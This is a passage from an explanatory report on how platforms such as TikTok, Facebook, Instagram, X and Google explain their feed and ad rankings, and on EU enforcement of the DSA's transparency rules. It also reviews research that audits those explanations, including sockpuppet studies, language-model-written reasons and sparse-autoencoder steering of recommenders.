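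Regulators have much better access. Under Article 40, the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, can require them to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms. National regulators can do the same for companies based in their country. Approved researchers can also request data, but only to study systemic risks and what platforms do about them. A researcher who wanted to check whether ad notices are faithful would have to frame the study around such a risk.

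Very large platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year, and the auditors may see data about the algorithms. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines the first published audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which the accounting firms EY and KPMG carried out. The paper covers the bans on profiling with sensitive data and on profiling minors, and users' control over recommendations, but not whether the ad notices are accurate.

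### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's cases on ad transparency have focused on the ad repositories. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2025), dates the start of the case to December 2023. According to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026), the fine covered three breaches. The Commission found that X's ad repository was not transparent enough and that access to it was unreliable, that X had obstructed researchers' access to data, and that its paid blue checkmarks had misled users.

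X had 90 working days to repair the repository, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's compliance plan, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Benzaamia and colleagues collected their X notices before the fine, so their results can't show whether the repository has improved.

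On the day it fined X, the Commission closed a similar case against TikTok without a fine. In May 2025 it had preliminarily found that TikTok's ad repository broke the rules, and TikTok then offered binding commitments. Agence Europe's *European Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on transparency of its advertising repository* quotes a senior EU official as saying that the aim is "not to impose fines at all costs" but to get platforms to comply. The commitments bind TikTok for five years, according to MLex's *TikTok's commitments under DSA published in EU's Official Journal* (2026).

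Some of TikTok's commitments could help outsiders study ad delivery. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act* lists among them the disclosure of the advertiser's targeting criteria and of figures on the people reached, by gender, age group and country. For reach, Article 39 requires only totals and a breakdown by country. If a courier firm targeted all adults and 80% of the people who saw its ad were men, an auditor could see the gap without access to the model. She would still have to find out whether the model, competing advertisers or the mix of people using TikTok had caused it.

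On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding against Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* says the finding focuses on how Meta assesses and reduces risk, not on the notices. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that the Commission also thought users lacked adequate tools for reporting such ads. Meta rejects the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

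By then the Commission had reached 20 preliminary findings under the DSA and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report. The Commission tells critics who find it too hesitant that its decisions have to stand up in court. That may help to explain why it began with the repositories, because an official can show that a search tool is missing information by using it. To prove that a notice is unfaithful, the Commission would have to make a platform explain its ad models, then test that explanation against the models.

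## Reasons shown for videos, posts and search results: TikTok, Facebook and Google

The platform's own models choose ordinary posts and videos, with no advertiser involved, so researchers can't check the stated reasons by buying an ad and comparing the notice with the ad's settings. They can instead open a new account, control everything it does, and compare the reasons it is shown with a record of that activity.

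### TikTok's "Why this video"

TikTok's main screen, the For You feed, plays one recommended video after another. In December 2022 the company began letting users see why a video was recommended. TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022) explains that users open the share panel and tap a question mark labelled "Why this video" to see a short list of reasons. TikTok described four kinds: the user's activity, such as watching, liking, commenting or searching; an account that the user follows or that TikTok suggests; a recent post from the user's region; and a video's popularity there. The company said it had tried to make the details of its "technical models" easier to understand, and promised more detail later.

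A reporter for dot.LA, a Los Angeles technology site, tried the feature and found that TikTok did not offer it on every video. For a Christmas sangria recipe, TikTok gave two reasons: "you shared similar videos" and "this video is popular in your country". The reporter did send recipes to friends, so the first reason was believable. But it would fit any recipe video, and the second would fit any popular video, so neither helps a viewer guess which video will come next.

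The notice also leaves out how much each reason counted, although TikTok had already published a rough order of importance. Tech Brew (2020) reported that the company classed watching a video to the end, sharing it and following its creator as strong signals. It classed the user's device, the user's language and being in the same country as the creator as weak ones.

### Accounts that never commented

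Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested whether TikTok's reasons were true. They used automated accounts (sockpuppets) to collect a large set of videos along with TikTok's explanations. Some accounts only scrolled, while others also liked videos, shared them or followed creators. The researchers then compared each explanation with what the account had done and with the video's metadata, such as its hashtags.

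Some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", appeared in every explanation. They may well have been true, since the researchers' accounts were new and TikTok (2023) says it starts new users who choose no interests on a general feed of popular videos. But a reason given for every video can't explain why TikTok picked one popular video over another.

Other reasons were false. TikTok gave one account the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended, though the account had never made a comment. This is the clearest of the many explanations Mousavi and colleagues found that did not fit the accounts' behaviour. The error is visible without any knowledge of the ranking model, because the account's whole history was known. Facebook's ad notices could not be tested this way because they used the vague word "may". TikTok's definite claim about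 the past has the advantage that it can be proved wrong, but few users could do this in practice. A user who has left 200 comments over two years has no easy way to tell whether one of them was on a similar video.

The audit doesn't show what caused the false sentence. The software might attach one stock sentence to a broad category of activity, and so tell a user who had only watched bread videos that they had commented on them. The model might predict that an account like this one would comment, and the software might word that prediction as a past event. Or the code might have a bug. A TikTok engineer with stored records like LinkedIn's could probably find the cause quickly. In the first two cases, the ranking could be working as TikTok intended, and only the sentence would need fixing.

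The 34% also doesn't estimate how many of TikTok's reasons are misleading, because it covers one reason on one account, and comparing reasons with behaviour catches only those that are false about the user. Suppose an account watches ten bread videos to the end, likes all ten, and is then shown an eleventh with the reason "You liked similar videos". The reason is true, but if the model relied only on watching, the explanation would still be unfaithful, because the eleventh video would have appeared without the likes. To find out whether the likes mattered, a researcher needs a second account that watches the same ten videos and likes none of them.

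### Repeating the TikTok audits in 2025

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, used pairs of accounts in this way to try to repeat two earlier studies of what personalises the feed, by Boeker and Urman (2022) and Vombatkere and others (2024). They borrowed a measure from Mousavi and colleagues that counts two videos as similar if they share a hashtag. They did not retest the "Why this video" reasons, but their results indicate which of those reasons could be the real ones.

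In January and February 2025 the team started new accounts in pairs and ran each account through four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart. One account was the control. The other differed in one respect: it watched some videos for longer, liked some, followed some creators or connected from another country. The team also ran pairs of identical accounts to see how much feeds differ by chance.

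| Question | Earlier studies | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest signal | Following a creator, with watching about as strong as liking | Watching |
| Effect of watching for longer | Little gain beyond 75% of the video | Little effect below 100%, strong at four times the video's length |
| Similarity between the feeds of identical accounts | 35% | 10% |
| Share of videos that match the account's interests | 30–50% | About 36% for chosen topics, 6% for chosen creators |

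If the 2025 results are right, the most faithful reason for many videos would be that the user watched similar ones for a long time. Knowing this would help users change their feeds. For example, a woman might watch a video of a road accident twice in shock and then get more of them. If TikTok told her that she had watched similar videos to the end, she would learn to swipe away sooner. If it wrongly said that she had commented on them, she would look for comments she never wrote.

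The 2025 team also found that likes and follows made through TikTok's website might not count. After the experiment, they requested the accounts' data from TikTok, as European privacy law entitles users to do. The record of watched videos matched almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary users who used only the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. The low influence of liking and following in 2025 may therefore be partly an effect of using the website. Lost records could cause a notice to omit a true reason, but they don't weaken the finding about comments, because they can't make a notice cite a comment that nobody made.

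The change in results between the studies has several possible causes, which Mosnar and colleagues could not fully separate. TikTok had changed. About one video in four was now an advertisement and one in twenty a livestream, both far more than before, and the code of the web pages changed several times during the study. The earlier work also had faults. Its accounts sometimes watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to be interested in than of other videos, which would give the system the wrong signal about their interests. One team's published code was incomplete and the other's had disappeared, so Mosnar and colleagues had to rebuild much of the method. The work took about nine person-months.

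The results can also depend on how similarity is measured. When the team tested location with a strict measure of shared hashtags, the American control accounts were 25–38% similar to one another, and accounts in other countries were about a tenth as similar. With a lenient measure, the figures were 80–90% for the American accounts and about 65% for those in other countries. The 25–38% range is also hard to reconcile with the 10% in the table, which describes American accounts that behaved identically too. Some of the apparent fall from 35% to 10% may therefore come from how the comparison was made rather than from TikTok showing people more varied videos.

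*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), a later audit by the same group, ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026, with a language model deciding which videos each account should watch and like. Feeds on American politics drifted towards videos that opposed the right, whereas earlier studies had found a drift towards right-leaning content. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may be responsible. If so, what TikTok promotes can change even when nobody at TikTok changes the model.

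The 34% figure may also be out of date, because TikTok could have corrected the sentence or introduced new errors with a single software update since the study came out in May 2024. The study still proves that TikTok released a notice that could give false reasons on a large scale, but it can't show how often this happens now. *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, a summary by KInIT, the Slovak institute where the 2025 team works, says that regulators may struggle to check audit findings that others cannot repeat, and recommends continuous audits. These are difficult to run because TikTok bans automated accounts. It banned five of the 2025 team's accounts towards the end of the experiment and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so fast that the team gave up.

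### Why a friend's post appears, and why it comes third

Facebook introduced "Why am I seeing this post?" in March 2019. Sethuraman (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This?*, called it the first time the company had built information about ranking directly into the app. A user opens the menu in the corner of a post and first sees how the post qualified for the feed, such as "You're friends with" someone or "You're a member of" a group (The Star, *Take control of your Facebook News Feed*, 2019). Facebook then lists what "generally" has the largest influence on the order: how often the user interacts with the person, Page or group, how often they interact with that type of post, and how popular the post is. It illustrates these factors with the user's own behaviour, as in "You've commented on posts with photos more than other media types," an example reported by the marketing news site Netimperative.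 The notice also links to controls such as unfollowing the author.

The reason "You're friends with Ben" is almost certainly faithful, because removing the supposed cause would change the result. If the user unfriended Ben, his next friends-only post would not appear. But the reason explains only why the post was a candidate. Facebook told The Star that users have thousands of posts available on average and time for a few hundred. If 600 of the available posts come from friends, "You're friends with" applies equally to the post at the top and to one the user never reaches.

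The part of the notice about order does concern ranking, but it describes what generally matters, which may not be what mattered for this post. In the earlier example, a stale count of Ana's comments pushed Ben's post down to 40th place. The notice on that post could have correctly listed her friendship with Ben and the importance of her past interactions with him, but she could not have learned from it that Facebook's equivalent of the count was zero.

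The link to controls is the strongest part of Facebook's design. People in the company's research said that transparency wasn't enough unless they could act on it, and Facebook put the explanation and the controls in the same place. Someone who is tired of Ben's posts can unfollow him from the notice and be confident of the result, but the options for seeing more of Ben's posts and fewer of another friend's have less certain results.

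### Meta's system cards

In June 2023 Meta published a more detailed account of its feeds. In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*, Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced 22 "system cards", public pages that each describe one ranking system. Fourteen cover Facebook and eight cover Instagram. He also extended the notices to recommended videos, where users would see how their activity "may have informed" the models, the same cautious wording as in Meta's ad notices.

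The cards are global explanations, close to what Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to put in their terms. The June 2026 version of Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes a process much like the one behind Instagram's Explore page. The system starts from posts by friends, Pages and groups, and a lightweight model picks about 500 for heavier models to score. The card lists ten significant predictions, each with up to five examples of the signals behind it.

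The list differs from the 2019 notice. Four of the ten predictions estimate the chance that the user will scroll past or skip something. Others cover opening a story in full screen, clicking on the list of people who reacted to a post, or following a link and staying on the other site. The signals include how many times the user has quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the past seven days. A user who reads this learns that ignoring a friend's posts probably counts against them, which the notice about friends and groups doesn't cover.

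Many of the signals are harder to use. One is the position of the post in the feed, which is puzzling because the system is supposed to determine that position. Meta may be correcting for the advantage of being near the top, as Airbnb did, but it doesn't explain this on the card. Another signal is itself a prediction of how likely the user is to interact with a post. A third, "An embedding to represent the viewer", is accurate but of no use to the reader.

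The card also omits the weights, and in the example of the loaf video and the football clip, changing one weight reversed the order. A reader who knew everything on the card, and even the predictions for her own feed, could still be unable to tell which post comes first. Clegg says that Meta also publishes the categories of signals for the Feed and how frequently the ranking process uses them, but frequency of use doesn't measure how much a signal changes the score.

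Meta at least had a measurement to guide its choice of the ten predictions. According to Meta's *Introducing 22 system cards that explain how AI powers experiences* (2023), it built internal tools to analyse the impact of each model, and its engineers helped translate the results into words. The cards are therefore something like a public feature-importance report without the numbers. Meta adds that the models and signals change frequently, and outsiders cannot check whether the ten on the card are still the ten that matter most.

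The controls on the card vary in how predictable they are. "Following" shows posts from newest to oldest, so a user can work out the order herself. "Show more" and "Show less" temporarily raise or lower the score of a post and others like it, but the card doesn't give the size of the change, how long it lasts or what counts as similar. The size is worth knowing because in Castleman and Korolova's trial of "See less" for ads, any effect was too small to separate from chance.

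### Google's "About this result"

Google Search has had a panel called "About this result" since 2021, which searchers open from the three dots beside a result. At first it mainly described the website, often with a passage from Wikipedia. Later that year Google added reasons why the page matched the search: it contains the search terms or related words, other sites use similar words when they link to it, or it suits the searcher's language or region.

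Like Facebook's "You're friends with", these reasons mostly explain how a page qualified to appear. Thousands of pages contain the words "sourdough" and "starter", so the page in ninth place could have the same reasons as the page in first. A baker who runs the ninth page would not learn from them how to move up to eighth.

Google's panel is more useful to searchers than TikTok's is to viewers, because its reasons are about the page and the query, which searchers can see. They can open the page and look for the words, and if Google has matched a related word they didn't mean, they can put their own word in quotation marks and search again. TikTok's reasons refer to a history of watching and tapping that hardly anyone remembers in detail, and the feed has no query to correct.

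An outsider could also test the panel's reasons more directly than TikTok's. A website owner could publish two similar pages, remove a search term from one, and see whether that page drops in the results while the other stays in place. The second page is necessary because Google's results change for many other reasons. The test would show whether the word affects that page's position, but not how much it would affect the position of other people's pages.

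### What people can judge after reading an explanation

Even a true explanation may not help its reader judge the ranking better. In 2018, before Facebook's notice existed, Emilee Rader, Kelley Cotter and Janghee Cho published an online experiment that tested this for Facebook's News Feed with several hundred participants. Some explanations focused on what the algorithm does, others on how it works or why it behaves as it does. After participants read them, the researchers measured their beliefs and judgements about the feed.

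All the explanations made people more aware of how the News Feed works. They also helped people decide whether it was biased and whether they had any control over what they saw. They were less effective at helping people judge whether the feed's output was correct or its behaviour sensible and consistent.

This split is roughly what one would expect from general explanations. Someone who reads that Facebook orders posts by predicted interest can conclude that the feed is a selection and that her own actions affect it. To judge whether the feed is correct, she would need to know which posts it left out, and to judge whether it is consistent, she would need to compare many decisions. A paragraph of text can't hold that information, and the system cards, though much more detailed, don't include it either.

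The experiment measured what people believed about the feed, not whether they could predict it. People can feel informed without being able to make such predictions. Hase and Bansal found that students' ratings of explanations did not show which ones helped. A stricter experiment could follow their design. Researchers could give a system card to half of a group of Facebook users, show everyone pairs of posts from their own feeds, and ask which post Facebook had placed higher. They could then ask what would happen if the user unfollowed a certain Page or watched fewer videos. Because the weights are missing, the card would probably help more with the second question than with the first.

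The more recent experiments on written explanations of AI predictions, described earlier, also cast doubt on whether readers who feel informed judge better. The exception is the study by Martens and others, in which stories built from the model's attributions for each case improved understanding. TikTok has not published how it generates its reasons, and the sentence about comments suggests that they are less closely tied to its model.

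### The companies' case for short reasons

Companies give two main public arguments for keeping explanations short, and a third follows from their commercial position. The simplest is readability, which is Meta's reason for limiting each card to ten prediction models when its apps use thousands of signals. In Platformer's *Meta's Nick Clegg on how AI is reshaping the feed*, Clegg said that the interaction between users and ranking is "invisible to the naked eye" and hard to explain to a layperson, and that people become suspicious when they don't understand it. The argument has some merit, since a notice with forty reasons would not help someone in the middle of a feed. Platformer commented that most users probably won't see the cards.

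But readability only justifies leaving things out, not giving false reasons. For an account that never comments, "You commented on similar videos" is false, while "You watched similar videos to the end" is about as short and could be true. Readability also doesn't justify choosing reasons that apply to every video, since a reader gains more from one specific reason than from two generic ones.

The argument about manipulation is stronger. Meta (2022) warned that too much information in its cards could let malicious actors reverse-engineer a system. Clegg wrote that "there's a limit to what we can disclose safely" about the signals that identify harmful content. If Facebook published exactly what makes it demote a post as likely spam, spammers would quickly adjust their posts. The cards give only examples of these signals, and it is hard to see how Meta could do otherwise.

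Exact reasons for ordinary posts could also reveal how the ranking model works. Suppose a feed scores posts by adding up points for different features, and the platform notifies a user that their eight comments on an author's posts, against an average of three, added 0.5 to a post's score. Dividing 0.5 by the five extra comments gives 0.1 per comment. Someone with a few hundred accounts could collect enough of these notices to reconstruct the formula. Reconstructing a neural network would take many more notices, but the principle is the same. Both spammers and rivals could use this method, so protecting trade secrets raises much the same issue.

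This is a reason to leave out the numbers, and perhaps to show only the largest one or two reasons, but not to give inaccurate ones. TikTok announced in 2020 that finishing a video was a strong signal, so it is already public that watching matters. Anyone willing to run automated accounts can measure the rest approximately, as Mosnar and colleagues did with a small team, and spammers and marketing firms can afford to do the same. Vague notices mainly withhold information from ordinary users, who have one account each and no control group.

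None of these arguments would stop a platform from checking its explanations before displaying them. TikTok knows whether an account has ever commented, so its software could check this before giving comments as a reason. Checking whether a true reason affected the ranking takes more work. TikTok's engineers would have to score the video again with the comments removed and see whether it still made the feed, much as LinkedIn's engineers override one feature in a live request. Doing this for a random sample of a few thousand notices would give an error rate, which TikTok could publish without disclosing any weights or signals.

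## Feeds without hand-made features: X's ranker and Instagram's "Your Algorithm"

TikTok's engineers could rescore a video without a user's comments only if they knew which of the model's inputs represent comments. This would be simple for most of the ranking models described so far, because an engineer designed and named each input, for example "number of comments on this author's posts". Some of the newest feeds use few or no such inputs. Their models process a user's recent activity as a sequence with one entry per action, much as a chatbot processes words, and training determines which patterns affect the ranking.

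### Nine comments among a thousand actions

In the earlier example, Ben's post came 40th in Ana's feed because one feature recorded 0 comments on his posts instead of 9. Suppose the feed now uses a sequence model that reads Ana's last thousand actions, including the nine comments, and adds 0.2 to a post's score if she has commented on its author's posts at least three times. An engineer who deletes the comments one at a time sees no change, because eight are always left. Shapley attribution gives each comment a ninth of the 0.2, or about 0.02. The engineer would have to find those nine small values among a thousand and notice what they have in common. If she already suspected the comments, she could delete all nine together and see the whole effect.

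A feature-importance report has even fewer named features to list here. It can measure how much the model relies on the twelfth most recent action, but that action is a like for one user and a skipped video for another. It can also compare broad kinds of information, such as authors and types of action, but will probably show that they all matter. Neither result would tell an engineer something like "the model ignores reviews", which is the kind of lead Airbnb's team was looking for.

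### What X says it removed

In January 2026, X published the code of a new ranker for its For You feed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised to release "all code used to determine" which posts and ads X recommends, with monthly updates. In the notes to the May 2026 version, X (2026) claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

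X's system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and uses a two-tower model to find posts from other accounts. It then passes them to Phoenix, a Transformer adapted from Grok-1, the open-source language model from Musk's company xAI. Phoenix uses the user's past likes, replies, shares and other actions to predict how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each post, from liking it to reporting it.

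The model is still used alongside hand-written rules. Before scoring, filters drop posts that are too old, already seen or from muted accounts. After scoring, one step lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly, and another adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A final filter removes spam, violence and gore.

The system also attaches a lot of hand-chosen information to posts, including engagement counts, language and whether the author is verified. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, a file-by-file reading, the independent developer Aras also describes a service called Grox, which gives posts a quality score and a "slop score", and a step that fetches a guess at the viewer's gender.

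Whether Phoenix uses any of this extra information depends on what the system sends it. Aras found that the code that builds the request to Phoenix is in a shared module that X did not release, so outsiders can't confirm X's central claim. The claim may still be true, since the extra information could serve other purposes, such as choosing ads.

X's paid blue badge shows how a ranking rule can become impossible to read once a model replaces it. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined X's older repository, which X first published in 2023 and last updated in September 2025. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of badge holders by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. In the 2025 version those multipliers no longer ran, and verification had become one input to a ranking model that X did not release. Readers of the 2025 code therefore could not tell whether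 the badge raised or lowered a score.

The 2026 notes list verification status among the data the system fetches before scoring, but do not state its effect. Even if the new model never receives this status, it may favour badge holders if it was trained on years in which the old rule boosted their posts and brought them more replies. Airbnb's early models similarly learned from bookings that their own rankings had produced.

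### The formula and its missing numbers

According to its notes, X combines the 15 predictions much as Instagram's Explore page does, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. Because the score is a sum, an engineer who knows the weights can calculate exactly how much each prediction contributed, without Shapley values. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2023 blog post by Messing, who found that a reply then counted 27 times as much as a like. Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance that a user will like a post and a 2% chance that she will reply. With weights of 1 and 27, the like contributes 0.10 and the reply 0.54. A notice that read "we thought you might reply to this" would be faithful to that step, even though a like was five times as likely.

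X could therefore give users an accurate but partial reason for each post. That reason would not explain why the model predicted a reply, or cover the adjustments for repeated authors and unfollowed accounts, which come later.

Outsiders can't make this calculation for the new ranker, because X published the formula without the weights. The notes show only that actions such as liking count for a post and actions such as blocking count against it. Glitchwire's *X open sources its algorithm again* reports that X also left out thresholds and age limits. In the older code, Bekavac and Mayer found 30 weights, all set to 0.0 by default, with the live values stored elsewhere.

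Twitter, as X was then called, published its weights in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* drew practical advice from them. The predicted chance of negative feedback had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by spending some time marking posts they didn't want. The 2026 notes show that "not interested" counts against a post, but not how much it counts compared with a like.

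X's new ranker, Phoenix, is easier to examine than Airbnb's latest models because it scores each post without reference to the other candidates. An engineer can delete part of a user's history, rescore one post and attribute any change to the deletion. X says the May release also includes a small, two-layer trained version of the model and a script to run it. These would let outsiders try such deletions themselves, although a two-layer model may respond differently from the live one. However, Aras found only a README file in the model's folder in the copy he checked.

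Published code can also mislead. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to undefined settings in old files that the 2025 feed no longer used. Someone who missed this could report those settings as working parts of the system. Their own audit may also have covered code that X had already replaced. According to Social Media Today, Musk said that the feed had been "purely AI" since November, before the new code came out, although X's help pages still referred to the older repository. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the 2026 code. They think such releases are mainly useful for showing regulators and researchers what to request under the Digital Services Act, such as the live weights and the instructions given to Grok.

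### A list of interests that users can edit

Instagram has tried describing a user's interests instead of giving a reason for each video. On 10 December 2025 it introduced "Your Algorithm" for Reels, its short-video feed. An icon opens a screen with an AI-written summary, such as "Lately you've been into creativity, sports hype, fitness motivation, and skateboarding" (Hypebeast, *Instagram Launches "Your Algorithm" Controls for Reels*, 2025). Below the summary, users can ask to see more or less of the listed topics (Design Compass, *Instagram Launches Reels Algorithm Adjustment Feature*, 2025) or type in their own.

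AFP's *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025) reports that the listed topics come from the user's viewing history. This doesn't establish whether the ranking model uses the list or another program writes it from the same history. The second seems more likely, because Meta's ranking systems represent users as embeddings, and a phrase such as "sports hype" looks like a translation of such data for human readers. If so, the summary could fairly describe what someone watches and still omit whatever made the model choose a particular video.

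Instagram could apply edits to the list by fetching more videos with a given topic label, adding points to their scores, or giving the preference to the ranking model as an input. These methods would not work equally well. Suppose a woman removes "true crime", but her history still contains 200 true-crime videos that she watched to the end. Unless Instagram also filters by topic, a model that uses this history could keep predicting that she will watch more, and her feed would stay the same despite her edit.

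Meta says recommendations adjust in real time. In *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, an Engadget reporter who added "snowboarding" as a topic was surprised at how quickly the feed seemed to adjust. Instagram had also tagged a skiing clip as "snowboarding", which suggests that the control works through topic labels on videos and so can be only as accurate as those labels. One person's impression can't show how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

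A better test would use pairs of accounts, as Mosnar and colleagues did on TikTok. Researchers would watch the same baking and football videos on both accounts, then remove baking from one account's list. If baking videos disappeared only from that account's feed, the control would work. The researchers could also check whether the list is accurate, since they would know everything watched on each account.

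Instagram also has a commercial reason to limit the control's effect. Social Media Today's *Instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all English speaking users* points out that AI-recommended Reels drive the app's gains in engagement, so letting people choose what they see could reduce viewing. It also predicts that most people won't use the feature.

### Reasons written by a language model

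A language model can write a fluent reason for any recommendation, so researchers have tried to tie these explanations to what the ranking model used. *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) starts by building a recommender with readable inputs. GPT-4.1 mini extracts what each reviewer wanted and what the item offered from past reviews of hotels, films or restaurants. Software groups these phrases into clusters. The features are how often each cluster appears in the reviews of a user or an item, and the sum of the ratings in those reviews. Boosted trees then predict whether the user's opinion will be positive, neutral or negative.

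To explain a prediction, FIRE selects the features with the largest positive or negative SHAP values. It passes their names and the predicted opinion to the language model, which writes 20 to 30 words linking one of the user's needs to a feature of the item. LinkedIn's templates did a similar job with fixed sentences.

FIRE lost little accuracy by using readable inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.73 for hotels, 0.72 for films and 0.65 for restaurants, while the best rivals scored 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63. Most of those rivals were designed to write review-like text, so the comparison does not show that FIRE would be as accurate as a commercial ranker.

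Sani and colleagues also checked whether each explanation mentioned the same need and the same item feature as the user's real review. FIRE's explanations matched the need in 50–57% of cases and the feature in 24–50%. The strongest alternative, PRAG, which retrieves text from old reviews, matched them in 46–50% and 22–36%. The paper describes FIRE as consistently better, but for restaurants PRAG tied on needs and matched features more often (29% against 26%).

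This check compares the sentence with the user's reasons, not the model's, so a sentence could match the review perfectly and still misreport what the trees used. The case for FIRE's faithfulness depends on the SHAP step, and the experiments do not include removing the named features to see whether the prediction changes.

The writing step can also introduce errors. As the prompt is described, the language model is given the names of the influential features but not whether each raised or lowered the score. If poor breakfast ratings lowered a hotel's score while everything else raised it, the model could still praise the breakfast. The prompt also requires the model to link a need to a feature, whether or not the trees combined the two. Sani and colleagues show such failures, including an explanation that offered an attentive concierge and spacious bathrooms to satisfy a wish for convenient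 dining.

In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (Cao, Dombe and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Walmart ran a removal test on a different design. The task is to predict which groceries a customer will buy again. A language model receives a card with 28 facts about one customer and one product, such as the number of days since the last purchase. It returns a score, exactly three facts that support its judgement, and a sentence for the customer. It has no access to the ranking model.

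To find out whether the cited facts mattered, Cao and colleagues replaced them with typical values and ran the products through two trained rankers, a boosted-tree model and a neural network. They did the same with three random facts and with the top three from attribution methods that do have access to a ranker, SHAP for the trees and Integrated Gradients for the network. The table shows how far NDCG for the top five products fell, on a scale of 0 to 100. A larger fall means the facts carried more information for that ranker, and a negative number means the ranking improved without them.

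| Facts chosen by | Instacart, trees | Instacart, network | Dunnhumby, trees | Dunnhumby, network | Walmart, trees | Walmart, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | −0.7 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| SHAP on the trees | 3.9 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 15.6 | 12.6 | 8.4 |
| Integrated Gradients on the network | 3.6 | 3.3 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.2 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 1.3 |
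| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 2.5 | −3.2 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o with a revised prompt and card | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 10.2 | 8.1 |

With the tree ranker, GPT-4o's choices did as well as the attribution methods on Instacart's data, but on Dunnhumby's the ranker did better without them. The revised prompt and card, which also showed whether each value was high or low for that customer, helped on all 18 of the study's measures for Walmart's own data, but on only 7 for Instacart and 8 for Dunnhumby. With 100 customers per dataset, small differences are weak evidence. Some facts also overlap, so a ranker can make up for a missing one, as Airbnb found with ablation.

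The sentences were accurate. On Instacart, 99.6% passed a check of their numbers against the card, and they rarely used a kind of evidence the model hadn't cited. A customer could therefore read a true statement about her shopping that had little to do with why the product appeared. Cao and colleagues recommend that a conventional model do the ranking, that engineers test which facts matter to it, and that a language model only write the sentence. They acknowledge that a template might write it equally well.

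### Finding concepts inside the model

FIRE and the Walmart study both depend on named inputs. For models that read raw histories, researchers have begun to look for readable concepts in the activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) trained a small Transformer to predict the next film someone would rate. It learned only from sequences of films, with no titles or genres, and represented each step of a history as 64 numbers.

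Each of those numbers responds to a mixture of things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites them as a longer list in which most entries are zero:

h = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = W′h + b′, trained to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of h)

Here x is the original 64 numbers, h is the new list of 2,048 and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from h. ReLU turns negative values into zero. The first part of the training goal rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many entries of h, so the network has to describe each step with relatively few. On average, about 102 entries were active.

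The researchers then measured how strongly each genre correlated with its best-matching entry. The correlation was 0.71 for horror and 0.64 for science fiction, but only 0.32 for drama and 0.29 for crime. The average over 19 categories was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best of the original 64 numbers. Other entries responded to Japanese anime, the *Star Wars* series or films from the 1980s, although nobody had given the model this information.

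A correlation shows only that an entry is active when a genre is present. To test whether entries affect recommendations, Klenitskiy and colleagues used a method called steering. They interrupted the model's calculation, set one entry to a chosen value, rebuilt the 64 numbers and let the model continue. For a user who mostly received action films and thrillers, setting the science-fiction entry to 2 added several science-fiction films, and setting it to 5 filled the list with them. Many of these were also action films or thrillers, so the user's other tastes still affected the list. Across all test users, for each of the five genres tested, the genre's share of recommendations rose steadily with its entry.

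Steering therefore supports the labels, but it also shows that a single entry may not capture a whole interest. For a user whose recommendations were all science fiction, setting the entry to 0 removed only some of the films. Removing them all took a value of −2, which never occurs naturally. Other parts of the model evidently also represented science fiction, so the explanation "because of your interest in science fiction", based on that entry alone, would have been true but incomplete.

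Steering also reduced accuracy somewhat. For settings between −2 and 2, NDCG for the top ten fell by less than 10% in most cases, but beyond 5 in either direction it could fall sharply. Much smaller differences in NDCG had mattered at Airbnb. However, NDCG here measures how well the system predicts what people watched next without steering, so some loss is unavoidable when a user asks for something different. A simpler method, which trains a classifier on films with known genres to find the direction to push, steered about as well overall, but the autoencoder can find concepts nobody has labelled.

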